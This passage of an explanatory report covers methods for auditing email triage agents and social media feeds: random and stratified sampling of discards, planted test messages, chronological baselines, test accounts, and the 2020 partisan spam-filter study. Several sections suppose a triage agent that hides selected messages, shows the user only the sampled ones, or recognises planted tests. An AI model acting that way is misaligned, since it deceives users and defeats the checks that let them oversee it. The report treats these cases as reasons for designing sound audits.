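Some legal teams follow an "accept on zero" rule, ending the review if a random sample of discarded documents contains no relevant ones. Otherwise, they give the sample to the software as training data, continue the review, and later draw another sample. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that repeating the test until it passes biases the result, because the process tends to stop when a lucky sample makes the software look better than it is.

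Suppose an agent's elusion rate stays at 1%. Its chance of passing any one test with 300 messages is 4.4%, but its chance of passing at least one of ten monthly tests is 36%, the same as its chance of passing a single test with 100 messages. If it passes only one of the ten and the operator publishes only that result, users can't know that it failed the other nine.

The operator can correct for repeated testing in two ways. One is to fix the number of tests in advance and make each one stricter. To keep the total risk of a false pass at 5% over ten tests, each test can have a risk of only 0.5%. Ruling out an elusion rate above 1% then takes a sample of about 530 messages with no misses, instead of 300. The other is to treat every test as a one-off. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that if engineers change a filter after seeing which messages it missed, they can't use the old sample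 to certify the new version and need a fresh one.

An operator that evaluates its own triage also has a reason to keep samples small. A small sample may contain no missed documents, which gives a misleading estimate of perfect recall (Webber, 2012, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*). In one of Webber's examples, a search finds only 25% of the relevant documents. With 100 documents sampled from those the search found and 100 from those it discarded, the average estimate is 31%, and about one time in 20 the estimate is 100%. Publishing a confidence interval with the estimate would remove most of the temptation to keep samples small, because a small sample produces a wide interval.

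At least one commercial product, Relativity's software for legal document review, already samples its own discards. According to Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a team sets the cut-off score, chooses a sample size or margin of error, and reads a random sample of the unread documents below the cut-off. The software stops updating its model during the test. It counts any document that a reviewer skips as relevant, so reviewers can't improve the result by avoiding difficult cases. An email version would need a more lenient rule, because a busy user who skipped ten of the 300 messages would raise the measured elusion rate from 1% to about 4%.

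If the team rejects the result, it can reopen the project, and the sampled documents become training data. This is a sensible way to improve the model, but a team that kept reopening and retesting until it liked the result would introduce the bias that Lewis and colleagues describe.

### Who draws the sample

The agent must not choose which of its discards the user checks, because it could leave the messages it was hiding out of every sample. Even if it didn't choose the sample, an agent with access to the selection in advance could show the user the selected messages and keep hiding the others.

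The mail server is a better choice for drawing the sample. It can close the discard log at midnight, pick ten entries at random, and send them to the user in the morning. The agent must finish its decisions before the server picks the entries. The log must also be complete, which the reconciliation check is meant to ensure. If the user reads only a summary, the pool it samples from should include the 1,200 messages that the summary omitted.

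When one company runs both the server and the agent, the user's phone could choose the sample. The server would first send the phone the number of entries in the day's log and a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. The phone would then pick ten random numbers and ask for those entries. The operator couldn't predict the numbers, and if it swapped an entry afterwards, the fingerprint would no longer match. This check would still miss any message that the operator had kept off the log from the start.

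Lawyers handle mistrust by sharing the results of the sampling. Grossman and Cormack's model protocol, adapted from a court order in an antitrust case about chicken, requires the side that ran the review to give its opponent a table listing every sampled document, the pile it came from and the expert's decision on it. The opponent also gets copies of the relevant documents that the review missed, unless they are legally privileged.

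### Who judges it

An elusion rate depends on someone's judgment of what is relevant, and people's judgments differ more than one might expect. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a law firm's test of a generative AI review tool on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. An expert had read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. The AI tool had found 88% of those 73, and an older machine-learning process had found 64%.

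The older process counted a document only if junior lawyers had also marked it relevant, and they had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted. When Cormack and Grossman applied the junior lawyers' decisions to both tools, the AI tool found 59.5% and the older one 64%. Without those decisions, the figures were 88% and 97%, although the older tool would then have needed far more human review. Cormack and Grossman hold a patent on a competing method, which also did well in their analysis, but the effect of the junior lawyers' decisions is clear from the figures.

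The user is the right judge for a personal inbox, but users are also inconsistent. Cormack and Grossman cite a study in which the same archivist judged the same documents twice. Of the documents the archivist marked at least once, 60% to 81% were marked both times, depending on the category. Small errors have a large effect because wanted messages are so rare among discards. If a user mistakenly marks 1% of unwanted messages as wanted, a sample of 300 will contain about three false alarms on top of the three real losses, doubling the measured elusion rate.

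For email, daily checks should give more accurate answers than one long session at the end of the month, because a resident who sees a water shutoff notice two weeks after the shutoff may well mark it as unwanted.

The judge should also not know what the filter decided. In Grossman and Cormack's protocol, an expert reads selected and discarded documents shuffled together and unlabeled. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work at Relativity, recommend a second pass in which the reviewers see where they disagreed with the software and may change their minds, as long as they log every change. An inbox could hide the filter's decisions in a similar way by mixing the day's ten sampled discards, unlabeled, into the ordinary new mail. In the evening it would ask the user about them and about a few messages the filter had let through. The user would get ten more messages a day, most of them unwanted.

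### Dividing the sample by sender

A simple random sample measures ordinary mistakes well but is poor at detecting systematic bias. Of the 45 wanted messages the agent discards, 20 come from small local organisations. Suppose these organisations sent 200 of the 4,500 discarded messages. A sample of 300 would include about 13 of their messages, of which only one or two would be wanted, too few to reveal a pattern.

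Stratified sampling divides the discarded items into groups and draws a separate sample from each. If the user checks 150 discards from local organisations and 150 from everyone else, the expected results are very different.

| Group | Discards | Checked | Wanted messages expected in the sample | Elusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small local organisations | 200 | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 4,300 | 150 | about 1 | 0.6% |

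To estimate the total loss, the server must weight each group by its size. Each local message in the sample represents 1.3 discards, and each of the others represents about 29. Without these weights, the sample would give an elusion rate of over 5%, when the real rate is 1%.

Researchers use the same correction when they check language models. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of race-blind charging, used a language model to look for names, race and other identifying details in 4,879 documents, before and after redaction. A human reviewer checked 103 of them. Short documents had about a 3.8% chance of selection and long ones 0.7%, and the analysis used those probabilities to correct for the imbalance. A triage agent's operator could similarly have a second model judge all 4,500 discards and the user check a small sample of its judgements.

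Stratified samples can reveal differences only between groups that someone thought to compare. They also make the overall estimate less precise, because one stray message among the 150 from everyone else now changes it by 29. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend simple random samples for most legal reviews and stratified ones only if there is a specific reason to suspect a difference.

### Sampling near the cut-off

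If a filter scores messages, unintentional errors tend to gather just below the threshold for showing them, where its classifications are least certain. If 500 of the discards scored within ten points of the threshold and included 25 of the 45 wanted messages, a random sample of 300 from those 500 would contain about 15 wanted messages, compared with three in a sample of all discards. Sampling near the threshold is an efficient way to find examples for correcting the filter or to decide whether the threshold is too high.

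Sampling near the cut-off is a bad way to find messages that were discarded deliberately. An attacker's rule that archives bank alerts works regardless of score, and a dishonest operator can give a message any score. Sampling there may also miss bias, because a filter that has learned to disregard local organisations may score their messages far below the cut-off. For software that keeps learning from reviewers, Ahmadia and colleagues suggest sampling across the whole range of scores to look for such blind spots. A user checking 300 messages might take 200 from near the cut-off and 100 from the rest.

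A second filter can also suggest which discarded items to check. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) examined how people and language models screen papers for a review about gaze. Four screening workflows had all excluded the same 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 would have kept 13 of them, and a recheck of those 13 found that 11 were clearly irrelevant but two had deserved a full reading. Checking 13 records took much less work than checking all 209 would have, but it left the other 196 unverified.

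### Pooling samples across users

One user's sample is too small to show a slight bias that affects all users. Suppose an operator discards newsletters from two political parties, and recipients wanted 1% of the discarded newsletters from one party and 1.5% of those from the other. A study would need about 7,700 discarded newsletters from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At ten messages a day, one person would need more than four years to check them all, but a thousand users could do it by checking 16 each.

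A gap could appear even if the filter treated both parties alike, because supporters of one party might be quicker to call a newsletter wanted. People who volunteer for such a study may also differ from those who don't.

Pooling can also expose suppression that affects many people. If an operator hid a newsletter about a lawsuit against it from all its users, and 10,000 of them each checked ten of their 4,500 discards, about 22 copies of that newsletter would appear in the pool. Any one user would see an ordinary mistake, but 22 reports of the same newsletter would stand out. Pooling does not help when an attacker targets one person's mailbox.

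Pooling users' samples puts their privacy at risk. Discards include clinic reminders, union circulars and party newsletters, and the list of senders alone can reveal a person's health or politics. To detect bias, users could send only counts, such as "checked eight from party A, wanted one". Their own devices would sort the messages into groups and could add a little random noise to the counts before sending them.

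Counts are not enough to find a particular hidden newsletter, because someone has to recognise that the 22 reports concern the same item. Devices could send fingerprints of messages instead of their text, but anyone with a copy of the newsletter could compute its fingerprint and learn who had received it. Bulk newsletters also often include the recipient's name, which would give every copy a different fingerprint. It might be safer to report only items from bulk senders and have an independent body release an item's identity only once a minimum number of users had reported it.

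### Planted test messages

Random sampling looks for wanted messages among those the agent discarded. A tester can also put messages known to be wanted into the mailbox and check whether the agent shows them. Legal review has a similar test, the Target method. Yang and colleagues explain that it draws random documents until it has found ten relevant ones, hides those ten from the review software, and ends the review only when the software has found them all. Lewis and colleagues calculate that this ensures recall of slightly over 74% with 95% confidence.

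If a server planted ten wanted messages in a mailbox and the agent showed all ten, the same arithmetic would apply. Ensuring recall of 95% would take 59 messages in a row without a miss. The guarantee holds only if the planted messages resemble the user's real wanted mail. The legal version draws its messages at random from the collection. A tester who invents messages will probably write clear ones with sensible subject lines, which an agent handles best. Copies of old messages that the user wanted would be more realistic.

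Planted messages can reveal bias in an agent if the tester sends them in pairs. For example, the server could plant 50 notices about interrupted services, each in two versions that differ only in whether the sender is a large utility or a small association. If the agent showed 45 of the utility's notices and 30 of the association's, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

Planted test messages are most useful against targeted suppression, provided that somebody suspects what the target is. If an attacker's rule archives everything from the user's bank, one planted copy of an old fraud alert exposes the rule immediately, while the monthly sample of 300 has only a 19% chance of including any of three hidden alerts. Grossman and Cormack similarly recommend searching the discard pile directly for rare but important documents. A user could search the discard log each month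 for the bank, the landlord, the tax office and words such as "final notice". Neither method helps with messages that nobody thought to look for.

A planted test message works only if the agent can't recognise it. Repeated wording, an odd timestamp or a sender with no history could give it away, and an operator that runs both the server and the agent knows which messages it planted. A user who distrusts the operator could ask friends to send test messages from their own accounts, though friends can't convincingly imitate an alert from the user's bank.

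The server should also keep the agent from learning from the test messages. It should record whether the agent would have shown each one, then remove it before the user reads it, because otherwise a planted fraud alert would eventually lead someone to cancel a bank card unnecessarily.

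## Chronological and unfiltered feeds as a baseline

Random sampling shows how many wanted items an agent discards, but one user needs many samples to find out whether the agent treats some senders worse than others. A quicker way to look for this bias is to compare the filtered view with a baseline, which is an unfiltered or differently filtered view of the same items, such as a chronological feed or a folder with all of the user's mail. The comparison shows which senders, topics or opinions make up a smaller share of the filtered view than of the baseline. A computer can do this because nobody has to judge whether each item was wanted.

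### A simple measure

The usual measure is a ratio of two shares:

ratio = share of the filtered view ÷ share of the baseline

A ratio below 1 means the group got less exposure than in the baseline feed. Researchers often report the ratio as a percentage change, so a ratio of 1.2 becomes an amplification of 20%.

Suppose the accounts that a resident follows have posted 40 times since yesterday, and the ranked feed shows ten of those posts.

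| Source | Baseline (40 posts) | Ranked feed (10 posts) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 20 (50%) | 2 (20%) | 0.4 |
| Friends | 10 (25%) | 4 (40%) | 1.6 |
| Entertainment | 8 (20%) | 4 (40%) | 2.0 |
| Housing cooperative | 2 (5%) | 0 | 0 |

The cooperative seems to have done worst, but ten posts picked at random would have left out both of its posts 56% of the time. A random pick would have included two or fewer posts from news outlets only about 3% of the time, so their loss is much better evidence of a skewed selection.

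Ratios are also undefined when the baseline count is zero. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a study of Twitter, avoids this by adding one to both counts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) uses ratios for long-run averages but subtracts one share from the other for single days, because on many days the baseline has no toxic posts.

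### Twitter's control group

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a reverse-chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues, some of whom worked at Twitter, compared this group of nearly two million daily users with a sample of users who had the ranked feed in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). They measured reach, the number of people who saw at least one post from a given set. Their data covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020.

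Ranking increased the reach of every major party, but in six of the seven countries the largest mainstream party of the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant.

When the researchers measured each politician separately, they found no link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose every politician reaches 100 users in the chronological feed and 200 in the ranked one. If two colleagues reach the same people in both feeds, their party's reach rises from 100 to 200. If two politicians from another party share the same 100 chronological readers but reach different people in the ranked feed, their party's reach rises from 100 to 400. Each politician's audience has doubled, but the second party has gained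 three times as many readers as the first. An auditor therefore has to decide what to count before seeing the results, to avoid picking whichever measure suits them.

The experiment measured what people saw but not how it affected their opinions. It probably understates the effect of ranking, because users in the control group still saw posts that others had found through ranked feeds and shared. The results are also dated, since they describe Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and renamed it X.

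### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run a similar experiment with consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while the others kept the ranked one. The researchers recruited US adults through invitations at the top of their feeds, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

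The research team's press release, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (University of Texas at Austin), gives the average share of each type of post and how much it changed. The chronological shares and ratios below are calculated from those figures.

| Type of post on Facebook | Ranked feed | Chronological feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | 15.6% | 0.87 |
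| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 0.59 |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.75 |

Facebook's ranked feed showed less content from untrustworthy sources and more uncivil content than the chronological feed. People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. The researchers found no significant change in political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over the three months.

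The figure for untrustworthy sources needs a correction because Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, many of them to limit false claims of voter fraud (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*). Using a different dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in that period. If the emergency changes caused the whole fall, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained about 3.4% untrustworthy content, and the ratio would be 0.78 instead of 0.59. This estimate is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and their dates don't quite match.

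Neither figure applies to Facebook now, because the company explicitly reduced the visibility of political and civic news in 2021 (*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, 2026).

### Experiments on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in 2023 without X's help. X let users choose between a ranked tab, "For you", and a chronological tab, "Following". The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they had mostly or always complied. Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed.

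| Type of post on X | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |

The ranked feed leaned towards conservative posts, even though participants saw nearly twice as many liberal ones. The ratio measures lean relative to the accounts users chose to follow, so a filter can favour one side while showing more posts from the other.

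People who had used the chronological feed before the study and were moved to the ranked one became more likely to hold Republican policy priorities (by 4.7 percentage points) and to view Ukraine's president negatively (by 7.4 points). Neither partisanship nor hostility towards the other party changed measurably. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effects.

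Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after they switched ranking off. This would also help explain why the Facebook experiment, which only switched ranking off, found no change in attitudes. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the study did not measure.

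A filter that changes whom people follow also changes their chronological feed, and so the baseline. After the experiment, conservative accounts made up about 24% of the chronological feeds of people who had been moved to the ranked feed, compared with about 15% for people who had stayed on the chronological one. If the ranked feed contained 27% conservative accounts, its ratio would be 1.8 against the original baseline but only 1.1 against the new one. An auditor should therefore save the list of followed accounts before the filter can influence it.

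Later studies found a similar lean on X. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 AI-operated accounts for 24 days in November 2024, and each account browsed both feeds. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in the ranked feed, while the change for left-leaning posts was not statistically significant. The effects varied widely between accounts. Toxic posts were 80% more common in the ranked feed for left-leaning accounts but did not increase significantly for right-leaning ones. The "For You" feed also includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so these ratios combine the effect of ranking with the effect of a larger pool of posts.

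Later work also challenges the idea that feeds have no effect on political attitudes. Science Media Centre Spain describes a ten-day experiment in 2024 in which a browser extension changed how much hostile political content 1,256 volunteers saw on X. Polarisation rose with more exposure and fell with less. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 users, compared five alternative rankings with the unaltered feed and reports that feeds can reduce polarisation without losing engagement. The 2020 result is still evidence about switching off Facebook's ranking for three months, but not about ranking in general.

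X's ranking has kept changing since these experiments. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, reported in July that X had started prioritizing posts from people who follow each other.

### False alarms

A chronological feed favours accounts that post often. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the top ten posts from each of Twitter's two feeds for 806 users in February 2023 and counted how often each account appeared.

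| Account | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 532 | 14 | 0.03 |
| The New York Times | 529 | 135 | 0.26 |
| Fox News | 266 | 68 | 0.26 |
| Joe Biden's presidential account | 206 | 295 | 1.4 |
| Elon Musk | 151 | 1,387 | 9.2 |

The drop for Reuters in the first row probably occurs because news outlets post far more than ordinary accounts. They take up more of the ten most recent posts, and a ranked feed removes that advantage. Someone who saw only that row might mistake the drop for suppression by Twitter. Posting frequency does not explain why Reuters lost so much more than The New York Times, but readers may respond less to a news agency's headlines. The New York Times and Fox News have the same ratio, so comparing them gives no sign of a political lean. Comparing similar accounts helps avoid false alarms.

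Musk's ratio is harder to explain away. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had deployed code to boost his posts, which he denied. The data can't show whether anyone boosted his posts deliberately, but they show that comparison with a baseline can pick out a single account if enough users' feeds are pooled.

The ratio also doesn't show which feed users would prefer. Milli and colleagues asked participants about each post and found that they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. Without such questions, researchers can't tell whether users would welcome or regret a fall in the share of news.

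Other baselines have biases too. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but a platform could fill it with whatever is most popular in the country. Compared with that feed, almost any ranking would seem to favour small accounts such as the cooperative's.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed reduces engagement on average but increases it in about a third of the months studied. An auditor who checks only one month could therefore find the opposite of the average effect.

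### Comparing an AI inbox with all mail

An email user can set up a cheap baseline by keeping the ordinary inbox and opening it in a different program from the AI view. Most mail services support IMAP, a standard protocol that lets other programs read a mailbox. A short script on the user's own computer can then compare the two views:

1. It lists the ID, sender and date of every message in the mailbox, including archived mail, spam and the bin.
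2. It lists the messages that the agent left in the inbox or, for a page like AI Inbox, the messages to which the page links.
3. It subtracts the second list from the first, groups the missing messages by sender, and calculates each group's ratio.

The result depends heavily on whether the baseline includes spam. In the mailbox with 6,000 messages, suppose small local organisations sent 280, of which 80 reached the inbox. Suppose also that 2,500 of the 4,500 discards were spam, none of it from local organisations.

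| Baseline | Local share of the baseline | Local share of the 1,500 shown | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 messages | 4.7% | 5.3% | 1.14 |
| The 3,500 that aren't spam | 8.0% | 5.3% | 0.67 |

The agent seems to favour local organisations when compared with a baseline that includes spam, but it reduces their share by a third relative to one that excludes spam. Excluding spam is more sensible, but it relies on someone's judgement of what counts as spam. If the script uses Gmail's spam label, it also removes any local notices that Gmail has mislabelled.

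A ratio of 0.67 doesn't prove that the agent is treating local organisations badly, because their mail might be less interesting than average. The user has to read some of the missing messages to find out that recall for this group is only 78%. The ratio shows where to concentrate a stratified sample.

Running the script every month would help expose targeted suppression, because each sender's past results serve as a baseline. Suppose the agent usually shows five of every six messages from the user's bank, but this month it hid all three that arrived. If each decision were independent, that would happen by chance about once in 216 months. A user with 200 such senders would get roughly one false alarm a month, which is few enough to check by hand. An attacker who hides one alert and lets the bank's other mail through would probably escape notice.

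The script can't list messages that the mail server refused or that an agent permanently deleted before the script ran. If it ran every few minutes and kept its own list of messages, it would catch most of these deletions.

### When one operator supplies both views

A company that runs both the filter and the baseline can change either. In November 2025, X began to rank its "Following" tab with Grok, its AI chatbot. Musk told users that they could "still access unfiltered chronological if you want", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk launches Following feed on X*. But a PiunikaWeb reporter looked for the option in the Android app in February 2026 and couldn't find it (*X Following feed not in chronological order*).

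Gauthier and colleagues and Morosini and colleagues used the "Following" tab as the baseline in their experiments. Anyone who repeated their comparisons with the default settings would now be comparing two ranked feeds. If both feeds halved news outlets' share, the ratio between the two shares would be 1 and the results would not show the lean.

An operator can also change the filter while researchers are studying it. The dates and exact effects of most of Meta's emergency changes in 2020 are not publicly known. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows researchers are watching could adjust its ranking to improve its image. There is no evidence that Meta did this, and its stated aim was to limit misinformation. Michael Wagner, the academic assigned to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall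 independence of the researchers", according to Iyer.

Comparing two views from the same operator cannot reveal an item that is missing from both. If a platform deletes a local cooperative's post, the post is absent from both the ranked and chronological feeds, but the cooperative still has a record of it. A group of local organisations could each list what they posted in a month, and some of their followers could check those lists against their chronological feeds.

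Email users who have their own domain can get an independent baseline by routing their mail through another company's server, which keeps a copy of each message and forwards the original to Gmail. A script can then find both the messages that Gmail refused and those it filed out of sight. But forwarding tends to break SPF checks, because the message reaches Gmail from a server that isn't on the original sender's list of authorized servers. Gmail may then refuse or mark as spam some messages that it would have accepted directly, so forwarding can cause some of the losses that the baseline is supposed to measure.

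## Test accounts and donated data

Comparing two views of one mailbox shows what a filter removed, but not why. A triage agent may demote the housing cooperative's mail because of the sender, the wording or something the resident did a year ago. Researchers can vary these causes one at a time in a test-account audit, using accounts they run themselves. They can also ask real users for records of what a platform showed them, which is called data donation.

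### How a test-account audit works

1. The auditor creates at least two accounts that are alike in everything except one feature, such as their location or a habit of liking food videos.
2. Both accounts run at the same time and receive the same items, as far as the auditor can arrange it.
3. A program records what the filter shows each account, and in what order.
4. The auditor compares the two records, then checks whether they differ by more than the records of two identical accounts do.

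Mosnar and colleagues repeated the older TikTok experiments in early 2025, giving each new account a random name, email address and date of birth. A control account and a test account each completed four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. In one version, both accounts watched every video in the same way, but the test account also liked those with certain hashtags.

Mosnar and colleagues measured the similarity of two videos by dividing the number of hashtags they shared by the total number of different hashtags on the two, so two shared hashtags out of ten gave 20%. Two accounts that behaved exactly alike had feeds with an average similarity of only 10%, down from 35% in one of the original experiments. Without a comparison between identical accounts, an auditor could easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a like.

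The measured effect of location on the feed also depended heavily on how similarity was scored. By the strict hashtag score, most accounts outside the United States resembled the American ones about a tenth as much as the American ones resembled each other. By a looser score, which counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag or part of one, the figure was about three quarters, so location still had an effect.

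TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the researchers had to exclude the country. The cause may have been proxy servers that weren't in the country they were listed under. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for deliberate suppression, since an operator that can recognise test accounts could also show them a cleaner feed.

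Test accounts work better for auditing email than for auditing feeds, because auditors can write the messages themselves, send them to every test inbox and know exactly what should have arrived. In a feed audit, they have to work with whatever the platform recommends.

### What real users' data adds

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them and give that copy to researchers. Researchers also commonly collect data through browser extensions. Andreou and colleagues used one to collect Facebook ads, and Gauthier and colleagues used one to save posts from X.

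Donated data shows how people actually behave. Mosnar and colleagues review an earlier study that used donated TikTok histories and found that people don't finish most of the videos they see. Researchers couldn't have learned this from a script that watches every video to the end. But they can't change one habit in a real person's past and compare the results, so donated data alone rarely shows what caused a difference.

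| | Test accounts | Data request | Browser extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Scripted | Real, often over years | Real, from installation onwards |
| Can researchers change one feature at a time? | Yes | No | Only if they also assign users to different conditions |
| Does it reveal withheld items? | If the auditor knows what was sent | If the operator recorded them and includes them | No |
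| Main weakness | The operator may recognise the accounts | The operator decides what the copy contains | Volunteers may differ from other users |

Researchers can also use one method to check the other. After the audit, Mosnar and colleagues requested TikTok's data on their own test accounts. The watch histories matched their records almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts used only through the website, while likes made in the phone app appeared as expected. TikTok's ranking may therefore never have used the test accounts' likes, which weakens the audit's finding that watching a video affects the ranking more than liking one.

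A mailbox owner could donate message counts by sender and folder rather than the mailbox itself. Counts such as two messages from a cooperative in the inbox and five in Updates would be enough to compare how an agent treats different senders, and would not expose the text of anyone's messages.

### Partisan spam filtering in 2020

The best-known test-account audit of email is *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022). Before the 2020 US election, the researchers created 102 accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They varied the account holders' names, ages and genders, and subscribed the accounts to the mailing lists of two presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. Between 1 July and 30 November, the accounts received 318,108 campaign emails.

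In the 22 accounts on each service whose mail was left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam, but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook marked more emails from both parties as spam: 95.8% of Democratic and 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails than for Republican ones. The account holder's age, gender and ethnicity, as suggested by the name, made no difference.

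The other 12 accounts on each service tested whether users could correct the filter. Four read every email, four moved everything in the inbox to spam every five days, and four moved everything in spam to the inbox. Reading had almost no effect on any service. Moving messages had a large effect on Gmail.

| Gmail accounts | Democratic emails in spam | Republican emails in spam |
|---|---|---|
| Left untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
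| Moved all inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved all spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

A Gmail user who wanted Republican newsletters could therefore have fixed the problem in a few weeks if they had opened the spam folder. In Outlook, moving emails out of spam in the same way lowered spam rates by only 5 points for Democratic emails and 8.3 points for Republican emails.

The two parties may write different kinds of email, so these figures alone don't show that the filter reacted to party. Iqbal and colleagues therefore compared similar emails. They trained a simple statistical model to estimate how likely an email was to come from one side, based on features such as length, capital letters, links and images. They paired Democratic and Republican emails with nearly equal scores and discarded those without a match. They repeated this with the words typical of six groups of topics. The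 gap in Gmail stayed above 40 percentage points in every matched comparison.

Matching can only remove differences that the researchers measured. They didn't match on the servers that sent the emails because they reasoned that the marketing firms involved are too large for filters to penalise. But each party sent more than 80% of its email through four such firms, and only two of the four were the same for both parties. Party and sending arrangements were therefore closely linked, and the data can't fully separate their effects.

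Iqbal and colleagues saw no reason to think that any provider had acted deliberately. They suggested that the filters might have learned a systematic lean from voters who marked campaign emails as spam. Gmail also sent a larger share of email to spam in weeks when campaigns sent more, and the Republican share rose as the election approached.

### Google's reply and the complaints that followed

In April 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) and two other Republican committees took the findings to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law. They argued that Google had made an illegal corporate contribution to Democrats by hiding Republican emails.

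Google (2022) replied that the same filters apply to all bulk senders, including its own YouTube, and serve a commercial purpose. It called 34 accounts far too few to represent 1.5 billion users. This objection is fairly weak, because the untouched accounts on each service gave very similar results, and another hundred would probably have done the same. Google's stronger point was that the researchers had not examined senders' network addresses, domains or authentication. If a campaign had misconfigured its domain, nearly all its mail could have gone to spam whatever its politics. Google also noted that the two sides had never sent identical emails, which the researchers had called the ideal test but couldn't arrange.

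Google presented no data of its own showing that domain settings explained the gap, although it was the only party that could have. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) notes that Google's reply did not explain "with any specificity" why the two parties' emails fared so differently. The commission still dismissed the complaint by six votes to none, according to its case summary, *MUR #7991*. Under the law, a contribution must be made for the purpose of influencing an election, so a commercial filter was not a contribution even if it favoured one side, and the commissioners did not have to decide whether it was biased.

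The RNC also sued Google in 2022. A federal judge dismissed the suit, let the RNC amend it, and dismissed it again, according to Techyes' *Judge dismisses republican national committee gmail spam case*.

The argument returned in August 2025, when the chair of the Federal Trade Commission wrote to Google's chief executive that Gmail's filtering might have broken consumer protection law (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). Ferguson relied on press reports that Gmail "routinely" blocked Republican messages and let through similar Democratic ones (MediaPost's *FTC Warns Google Over Allegedly Partisan Spam Filters*). Google answered that its filters apply equally to everyone, whatever their ideology (TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*).

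*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes an estimate by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell of donations lost on WinRed, a platform that processes Republican donations. First-time donations on WinRed ran 75% below normal among Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo users from 30 June to 15 September 2025, the day Google stopped using a spam blocklist that had wrongly flagged the fundraising emails. A second slump of 83%, between February and April, affected only Outlook users.

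Ellis and Powell estimate that Republicans missed 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. That is about $820 each, a lot for a first online gift, so the total probably includes money they expected the same donors to give later. The estimate measures lost income, not whether recipients wanted the emails. The blocklist is still informative. If users of three rival companies stopped donating at the same time, a fault in something the companies shared is more likely than a partisan decision at Google.

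Google tested an exemption from spam filtering for political emails in 2022 and ended the test in early 2023. In August 2026 it announced a "verified sender" programme, due to start on 8 September, that lets political groups registered with an election authority bypass the filters (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). Campaign Verify, a nonprofit, checks their identity. Participants must keep the share of their emails that users mark as spam below 0.3% over any 14 days.

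The programme treats the parties alike, but Google, rather than the user, controls its allow-list. It also does not exempt small organisations outside politics. A housing cooperative with a faulty domain record gets no help, though its residents probably want a notice about their water more than most voters want another fundraising email.

### Findings that go out of date

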